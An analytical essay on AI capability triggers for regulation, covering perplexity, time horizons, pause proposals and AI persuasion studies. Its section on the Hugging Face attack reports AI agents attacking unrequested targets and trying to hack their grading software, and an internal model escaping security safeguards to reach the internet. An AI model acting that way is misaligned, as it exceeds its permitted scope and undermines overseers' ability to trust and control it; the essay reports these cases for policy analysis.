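| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that OpenAI tested on open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

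Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so a measure of prediction should stay informative when particular benchmarks go out of date. He also expects AI to speed up research on pre-training, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace. A limit based on perplexity would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done.

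This is a serious argument, but it also shows why the limit is hard to choose. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about OpenAI's graph. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where. If nobody can predict what a model will do at 0.70, that is a reason for caution before reaching it, but it gives a regulator no particular reason to set the limit there rather than at 0.66 or 0.72.

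Prediction and ability may also be correlated partly because everything about the models improves over time, and thezvi asks how much of the correlation this explains. OpenAI's newer models have lower perplexity, but they have also had more post-training. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the same post-training to several base models with different perplexities and compare the results.

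### Why the scores are hard to compare

A model's perplexity depends on the text it is tested on. Computer code follows strict rules and is repetitive, so a model may predict it much better than it predicts a novel. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would do badly on OpenAI's codebase because of what they were trained on, which makes the score a poor guide to their general abilities. A rival whose model had seen little code in OpenAI's style could have the same problem. Rivals also can't run the test unless OpenAI lets them see the code.

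Perplexity scores also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage of 1,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter). Model A's tokeniser splits it into 250 tokens, and the model's average loss is 2.0 per token, for a total of 500. Model B's tokeniser splits it into 200 longer tokens, and the model's average loss is 2.4 per token, for a total of 480. Model B predicted the passage better, but its perplexity is 11.0 and Model A's is 7.4, so a rule restricting models with a perplexity below 10, for example, would restrict Model A and not Model B.

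One solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Model A then scores 0.72 bits per byte and Model B scores 0.69, so the better predictor now has the lower score. Suleyman suggested this measure when Microsoft published a score for its model MAI-2 Base. The model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use its test text, which Suleyman called a special case. An industry standard would need text that every developer could be tested on and none had trained on.

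Even OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable with each other. thezvi reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the graph's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

More basically, perplexity does not capture the gains from reasoning. Working through a problem in many written steps before answering lets a model solve much harder problems, but does not make it better at predicting the next token of someone else's text. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled during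 that period. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have registered almost none of that progress.

Good prediction also doesn't guarantee true answers. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict common mistakes, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. This matters less for setting a safety trigger than for choosing a chatbot, since an unreliable model can still be dangerous.

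### A limit stated relative to people

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into a broader proposal. OpenAI now calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

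The first condition for proceeding would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current forms of auditing to work less well as models improve, and says developers might, for example, have to develop a successor to this kind of monitoring. If the purpose of the limit is to keep people from losing control of something they can't understand, better understanding is a good reason to let development continue.

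But OpenAI has suggested only a measure and part of a response. It hasn't set a threshold or said who would decide when it has been reached. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Pachocki's essay had also left open what the monitoring milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

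The measure is also a poor basis for a limit set relative to human performance. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues ran two experiments comparing people with language models, one on how often they guessed the next token correctly and the other on perplexity. People did consistently worse than even GPT3-Ada, a relatively small model from before ChatGPT. By this measure, AI was already superhuman while it was still far worse than most adults at ordinary reasoning. A rule forbidding models to predict text better than people would have stopped development before ChatGPT.

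The comparison with IQ fails for the same reason. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the average, while a log-perplexity of 0.76 ranks a model against other models tested on the same text. No log-perplexity score marks the point at which a model becomes as intelligent as a person.

OpenAI could still use perplexity if other tests showed how it relates to human performance. Suppose developers agreed not to build a model that could outperform a team of 20 expert researchers, and testing suggested that models reach this level at a log-perplexity of about 0.72. The developers could then adopt 0.72 as a provisional limit. Because they can measure log-perplexity throughout pre-training, they could stop before reaching the limit, without waiting to compare a finished model with researchers.

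However, the conversion would go out of date whenever developers found better ways to use a base model. A limit that testers set by watching GPT-4 work would have been far too lenient for GPT-5.2, even though the two models had similar scores. Testers would have to repeat the comparison with people after each important advance in reasoning or tools, and might have to tighten the limit even if no one had trained a better base model. OpenAI's proposal to relax limits as people become more capable raises the same problem, since perplexity doesn't measure what people can do.

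The case for the proposal is stronger if perplexity is one of several measures. Perplexity would show progress in pre-training that compute may not reflect when training becomes more efficient, and other tests would show progress in reasoning. thezvi supports publishing the scores on these grounds, even if they can't yet be compared across companies, because changes within one company's models are informative. Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations, though securities rules may prevent it from publishing its scores until at least mid-December.

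### Time horizons and capability indices

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it compares AI with people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

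Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and α controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. If a model has a horizon of four hours and α is 0.7, with logarithms to base 2, the formula predicts that it will complete half of four-hour tasks, about 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and about a third of eight-hour tasks.

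A legislature could easily explain a threshold of "tasks that take a skilled person a week", but whether a model meets it depends on who that person is. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR found its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its recruited participants on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. Estimates of how long a task a model can complete have also become unstable for the strongest models.

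The Epoch Capabilities Index takes in many more kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Few models have taken all the tests, so Epoch estimates each model's capability (C) and each benchmark's difficulty (D) together, using a similar formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. With α set to 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. Researchers can then compare a strong model that has taken only hard tests with a weak one that has taken only easy tests, if enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests to link the two.

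The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150, because it had changed the units. A law would therefore have to specify a version of the index or define its threshold relative to a known model. It would also need a rule for adding benchmarks. If Epoch added several difficult coding tests, a model unusually good at coding could rise above the threshold without having changed.

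### Equal units or only an order

Lewis argues that none of these scales has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether one point on a capability index is the same increase in ability at 100 as at 150. If METR's time horizons were read as amounts of capability, Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would, oddly, be a bigger advance over Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI at all.

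The capabilities index has the same problem, because its units depend on an assumed shape for the curve relating ability to test scores. Other curves can fit the data about as well and give different gaps between models. Perplexity has an exact mathematical definition, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time. Someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent, even though reaction time is weakly related to intelligence.

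A pass-or-fail threshold can still work despite this objection, because it only requires that more capable models get better scores, whatever the size of the gaps between them. For example, a limit of 0.70 in log-perplexity restricts exactly the same models as a limit of 2.01 in perplexity. Lewis makes the same point about exams, where scores usually serve to rank people or to decide who passes. He thinks a good benchmark puts models in roughly the right order even when the gaps between their scores are meaningless.

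Equal units matter more for a series of limits than for a single one. Suppose developers agree to stop for a safety review after every fall of 0.06 in log-perplexity. Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 23 per cent of the remaining gap, and if it is 0.60, the same fall closes about 38 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow larger and larger jumps in ability between reviews. Developers could avoid this by setting each new limit only after studying the models at the last one.

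OpenAI's first principle also requires more than a ranking, because deciding how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence requires a way to measure the gap. A ranking can show that a model is ahead of people, but not by how much. A law could avoid the problem by naming particular tasks, for example by forbidding a model that can do a year's work of a 100-person research team in a week. That would make the limit much clearer, but it would also turn a general measure into something closer to a threshold on a dangerous capability.

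Time horizons can even rank a more capable model below a less capable one. Lewis reports that if METR's data are edited so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it had failed, its time horizon falls by about 25 per cent, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses the 50 per cent line sooner. If a law set its threshold at ten hours, this improvement would lower the model's time horizon from about 12 hours to about nine, and the law would no longer cover it.

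Errors of this kind matter most near the threshold, where a small change in method can decide whether a model crosses it. A legislature could reduce the risk by treating any model within a stated margin of the threshold as having crossed it, and by using a second measure with different weaknesses. Lewis thinks economic indicators may be the least bad summary of AI's progress, since people care about jobs and output for their own sake. But he accepts that they lag behind the technology, so a trigger based on them would lose the early warning that makes general measures attractive.

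## The case for acting before any test is passed

A government could act before any model reaches a threshold. People who favour this expect triggers to fire too late, either because nobody will agree that a result is serious or because safeguards take longer to build than dangerous models. Some want a pause in AI research now, while others want duties that apply to every advanced model, whatever its test scores.

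### Smoke without an alarm

The best-known argument against waiting for a sign comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time.

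If three students each had an independent 75 per cent chance of responding, all three would fail to respond in only about one group in 64. Eight groups is a small sample, but five with no response is far more than chance would explain. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and so sees only people who look calm.

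A fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that it has gone off and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yet the alarm is poor evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, and he considers smoke from under a door better evidence. Since people leave for alarms but hesitate over smoke, he concludes that fear of embarrassment holds them back more than doubt about the fire.

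Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people can always explain an impressive result away. Sometimes they are right. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky says we would need statistics from many planets that had developed artificial general intelligence to know that some milestone reliably comes ten years before it.

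Yudkowsky also does not think that experts can provide the warning. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One predicted that no program would reach 80 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles that involve working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result then was between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a new method had reached up to 70.

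Yudkowsky chose these examples because the forecasts went wrong or nearly did. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The examples therefore give little reason to think AI is always about to make a leap, but they show that a confident expert may be no better informed than a doubtful one.

He was also arguing for starting research on AI safety, which costs little compared with halting an industry, rather than for restricting AI. And he was criticising people who were waiting for an unspecified sign, whereas a good trigger specifies both the sign and the response. He did anticipate proposals for such triggers, and predicted that each person who wrote one would choose something different. Current proposals use imitation games, laboratory tasks, operation counts and perplexity, which suggests he was right about that.

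### Agreeing on the alarm in advance

One reader who largely agreed with Yudkowsky suggested a way to build an alarm. Researchers would agree in advance on a set of tests and the score at which everyone should pool their resources to work on safety. Developers would add training data or computing power gradually and test the system as they went. They might stop at the level of a chimpanzee, in the hope that a system at that level couldn't deceive them. The tests would have to rule out the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The agreement would also have to be very strong, or a high score would become another milestone to argue about.

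The reader saw some of the difficulties. An AI system might have such an unusual mix of abilities that no animal would be a useful comparison, as is the case with today's language models. News of a high score might also start a race to build the next system.

Even so, an agreed test answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. People leave a building when the fire alarm goes off partly because that is the rule, whatever they privately think about the fire. Similarly, if a law requires an audit at a certain score, a company can submit to one without admitting that it is frightened, and it knows that its rivals have the same duty. The trigger can work even while people disagree about the danger. But legislators still have to agree to pass the law while the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

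In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a less demanding kind of milestone, an early warning sign in AI research like the canaries miners once used to detect bad air. They suggest asking experts which advances a transformative system would require, then drawing a graph of how those advances depend on one another. An advance that many others depend on is a good canary. They illustrate the method with harmful effects of language models and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

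A canary is a milestone that serves as a warning but doesn't oblige anyone to act. It shows regulators what to monitor and gives the public time to influence what happens next. Because a false alarm takes up little more than some attention, the milestone can be set much earlier than anyone would accept for a pause. The weakness is that people may ignore a warning when everyone around them does, as the students in the smoky room did. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring a named official to publish a response within, say, 30 days of the milestone being reached.

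### How early a trigger has to fire

Even a trigger that everyone accepts is of little use if it leaves no time to prepare. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every D months and that safeguards take T months to build. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) while developers build them, so the threshold has to be at this fraction of the dangerous level:

threshold ÷ dangerous level = 2^(−T/D)

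If safeguards take 12 months to prepare and the ability doubles every four months, it will double three times before they are ready, so the threshold must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, the threshold can be set at about three tenths of that level.

| Time needed for safeguards | Threshold if ability doubles every 4 months | Threshold if ability doubles every 7 months |
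|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% of the dangerous level | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours, on a measure such as METR's time horizon. If safeguards take a year to put in place, the trigger would have to be set at 10 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or at about 24 hours if it doubles every seven.

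The preparation time has to include delays in the trigger. If a developer tests its models every three months and officials take another month to reach a decision, a preparation time of 12 months can become 16. With a four-month doubling time, that lowers the threshold from one eighth to one sixteenth.

The legislature also has to predict the pace of progress, which can change. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. If a law assumed a seven-month doubling time and set its threshold at three tenths of the dangerous level, and the pace then doubled, developers would have six months to do 12 months' work. They would also have less time if the danger began at a lower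 level than the legislature expected. With a four-month doubling time and a threshold at one eighth of the expected level, a danger that began at a quarter of that level would leave them four months instead of 12.

A threshold this low will catch many harmless models, so it is better to respond by starting to build safeguards than by pausing. If building them takes longer than the time left before the danger arrives, no future threshold is early enough. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he was right, and the defences take a year to build, a trigger would have had to start that work by that month at the latest.

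### When early action is worth the cost

A simple rule is to act when the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a new generation of models has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, so it would be worth paying $2 billion for a precaution that would prevent the damage, but not $10 billion. If the precaution would prevent only half the damage, it would be worth at most $2.5 billion.

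This rule compares acting with doing nothing, but the usual alternative is to wait for a test. A perfect trigger would be much cheaper than acting at once, because developers would pay the $2 billion only in the 5 per cent of cases where the models were dangerous. A trigger that always fired too late would save nothing. Let p be the probability that the models are dangerous, H the harm, C the cost of the precaution and t the chance that the trigger fires in time when the danger is real. Ignoring false alarms, the expected cost of waiting is:

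p × [t × C + (1 − t) × H]

With a $2 billion precaution, waiting is better than acting at once only if t, the probability that the trigger would give timely warning, is above about 0.61. With a $200 million precaution, t would have to be at least 0.96.

These figures are invented, and people disagree enormously about the real ones. But the calculation shows why someone might sensibly want minimally disruptive precautions now but prefer to wait for a test before a highly disruptive pause. Two people who agree on how great the danger is can also differ on whether to wait, because one trusts the tests more.

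### What the attack on Hugging Face can show

The events of summer 2026 look at first like a clear case of a trigger firing late. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 7 August, 27 days after the attack began, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level for cyber capabilities. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, 52 days after the attack began.

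But the delay matters only if Astra took part in the attack. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents without identifying their models, and the dates alone can't settle the question. If an early version of Astra was among them, OpenAI was running the model before it had worked out how dangerous it was, and the finding of Critical came too late to prevent the attack. If the agents all ran on models that OpenAI already treated as High, the later finding about Astra was irrelevant. The High classification had already triggered safeguards, and the fault was that they didn't cover every run, a gap OpenAI has acknowledged.

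Whichever models took part, they attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. If a test can itself cause the harm, waiting for its results may mean acting too late. Developers therefore need some safeguards, such as isolation and close monitoring, before they run the first test. This is a good argument for acting before any test is passed, but only for measures that make testing safe.

Amodei argues that every leading developer should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar though less severe incidents.

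Business Standard reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In Yudkowsky's terms this was smoke, a warning sign that a sceptic could still call one company's mistake. A company can learn from a small accident, but the first accident with a more capable model may not be small.

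### Measures that don't depend on a score

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited recent incidents as a reason to act. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued in September 2026, mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security. The California Government Operations Agency followed in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

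The report's emergency shutdown power would not require a test score. UA.News reports that state officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system itself.

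Officials could therefore respond to an attack in progress or to evidence from a whistleblower, even if the model had passed every test. But they could use this power only once danger was imminent. There would be no time to build anything by then, so they would have to rely on what developers had already prepared. This is why it matters that another recommendation would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A shutdown still could not retrieve weights that someone had already stolen.

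Other parts of the plan would take effect much earlier. Companies would have to meet state safety standards and undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The recommendations aren't binding unless the state legislature turns them into law.

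In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation and some steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted this, WPXI reports, and Amodei said the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

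As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Security and safety research can go ahead in the meantime. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. The wait would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, so someone would still have to assess the model's capabilities but wouldn't have to show that it was dangerous. This would give researchers time to study the model before developers used it to help build another.

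Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and developers can make it safe. In his September essay he also argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. This is a good argument against acting as early as possible when the purpose is research on the models themselves. It is much weaker against early work on protecting weights or agreeing how countries could inspect one another's data centres, because neither requires a dangerous model to study.

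The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, thinks that Amodei's measures would gain too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's estimates:

- A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.
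- A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two and four weeks.
- The six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that the model slightly underestimates this.

These are medians with wide uncertainty, from a group that favours a pause. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimate for the six-week delay is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continues. It also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to improve security. Better security could prevent a theft even if the next model arrived almost on schedule. Still, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and on these estimates his proposed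 law would gain only a few months.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than set rules that apply when a model reaches a capability threshold.

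### Paying for a pause, and ending it

Acting without a trigger means making sacrifices before anyone has shown that they are necessary. Amodei calls even a six-week delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature regulation could also be badly designed and obstruct progress, because the risks are still poorly understood.

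A voluntary pause is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pre-training or will see when it begins, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. An international pause would have larger problems. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) notes that governments would find it much harder to monitor algorithm research than access to chips. As algorithms improved, cheats could do more with any computing power that escaped the agreement. Carlsmith also worries that a pause could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian states or provoke a backlash. And if progress built up during the pause, society might have to adapt to all of it at once when the pause ended.

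Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for being able to slow AI development, which he calls "building the brakes". People who oppose all restraint but admit that humanity might need it to survive have no plan for that situation. Governments have some leverage because the leading companies depend on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Preparing to use that leverage would be far less burdensome than a pause and doesn't require proof that a pause is needed. Karnofsky similarly recommends trying out provisional commitments early and revising them as people find their faults, instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting.

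The best argument for starting a pause now is that it may not get easier later. Dickens makes this argument about waiting until AI reaches human level. By then, many more businesses are likely to depend on AI, and governments may be more afraid of falling behind.

None of these replies explains how a pause would end. Lifland wants to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, so somebody would have to decide what evidence was enough. Carlsmith thinks countries would find it harder to jointly approve further development than to halt it, because inspectors might need to see secret algorithms. Amodei's position has a similar gap. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of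 why Amodei expects the company to notice if that were the case.

Acting early would still require tests. During a pause, developers would need them to show that it was safe to continue, whereas most triggers let developers continue until a test result gives a reason to stop.

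## Does matching humans on a test predict danger?

A test predicts danger only if dangerous models pass it more often than harmless ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and 8 of those 10 pass a Turing-style test. If 72 of the 90 harmless models also pass, 8 of the 80 models that pass are dangerous. That is 10 per cent, the same rate a regulator would get by picking models at random. If only 9 of the harmless models pass, 8 of the 17 that pass are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous.

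Nobody knows what proportion of the models that pass are dangerous. But Jones and Bergen have already found several models that pass a short test when given a good persona prompt, and as more models pass, passing becomes less useful for identifying the dangerous ones.

### Four kinds of system

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | A chatbot that a fraudster uses to pose as a bank clerk | A video-game character that chats like a person but knows little and has no internet access |
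| **Fails** | A biological design tool that can propose toxic proteins but can't hold a conversation | A program that sorts holiday photographs |

A Turing-style trigger suits a chatbot that could be used to impersonate people for fraud. It may also flag a model whose main danger is something else, such as writing computer viruses. In that case, the test has flagged a dangerous model only by coincidence, and a response designed for impersonation, such as requiring the system to identify itself as AI, would not stop it from writing viruses.

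The game character causes a false alarm, and a harder test might not prevent it, because a designer can make a character more convincing without making it more capable.

A molecular design tool is the most serious case for a legislature that relies on a Turing-style test. A biologist describes the molecule they want, and the tool returns candidate designs. Legislators can usually catch more dangerous systems by lowering a test's threshold, but no meaningful pass mark would catch a tool that can't hold a conversation.

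The photograph program rightly sets off no alarm, but its result is the same as the design tool's.

The same system can also be dangerous for one purpose and harmless for another, so each type of harm requires separate evidence on whether matching humans on a test predicts danger.

### Posing as a person

The link between matching humans on a test and danger is closest for impersonation. In *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) argues that the test measures whether an AI can replace a human in some setting without another human noticing. He doesn't think it measures progress towards artificial general intelligence. It doesn't need to measure that progress to be relevant to impersonation, because a scam victim is in much the same position as the test's judge.

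Ordinary scam victims should be easier for a model to fool than judges, because a judge knows that a machine may be present and is looking for it, while most people answering a message from their bank are not. But a scammer often has to pose as a particular person, such as the victim's daughter, and the standard test measures only whether the machine can pass as human. A better test of scam risk would have the machine imitate someone the judge knows.

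Sexton also gives examples of harm that a Turing-style test would miss, because the users knew they were talking to an AI. His second test, which he calls the Garland Test after the director of *Ex Machina*, is whether someone who knows they are talking to an AI still comes to believe it is conscious. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly said he believed this of his company's language model. Sexton also notes that general-purpose chatbots, which don't pretend to be human, have sometimes reinforced users' delusions until they became medical emergencies.

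He wants chatbots to carry maturity ratings like those on video games, based on features such as sexual content, manipulation and claims to be sentient. This mild response seems about right for a harm that varies so much with the user, and the ratings could cover chatbots that openly admit to being AI.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a different skill from passing as human, though people often discuss the two together. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

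In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

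The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
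|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |

These are large differences for a single conversation. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of debaters. The researchers also gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI from 6.0 points to 4.1, by an estimate that compares each group with the AI in its own experiment.

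In one of the experiments, the same change made the AI seem more human and less persuasive. The AI normally replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply at about the debaters' speed and length, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like. It also became 4.2 points less persuasive, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The change would therefore probably improve the AI's performance in a Turing-style test while reducing its ability to persuade.

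The delay that Jones and Bergen added to the AI's replies is sensible in a test of imitation, but it would hide much of the danger if a regulator used it in a test of persuasion. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

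In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 per cent. People may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

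Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. These results make lasting changes in public opinion somewhat less worrying, but a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election only needs the effect to last until they vote.

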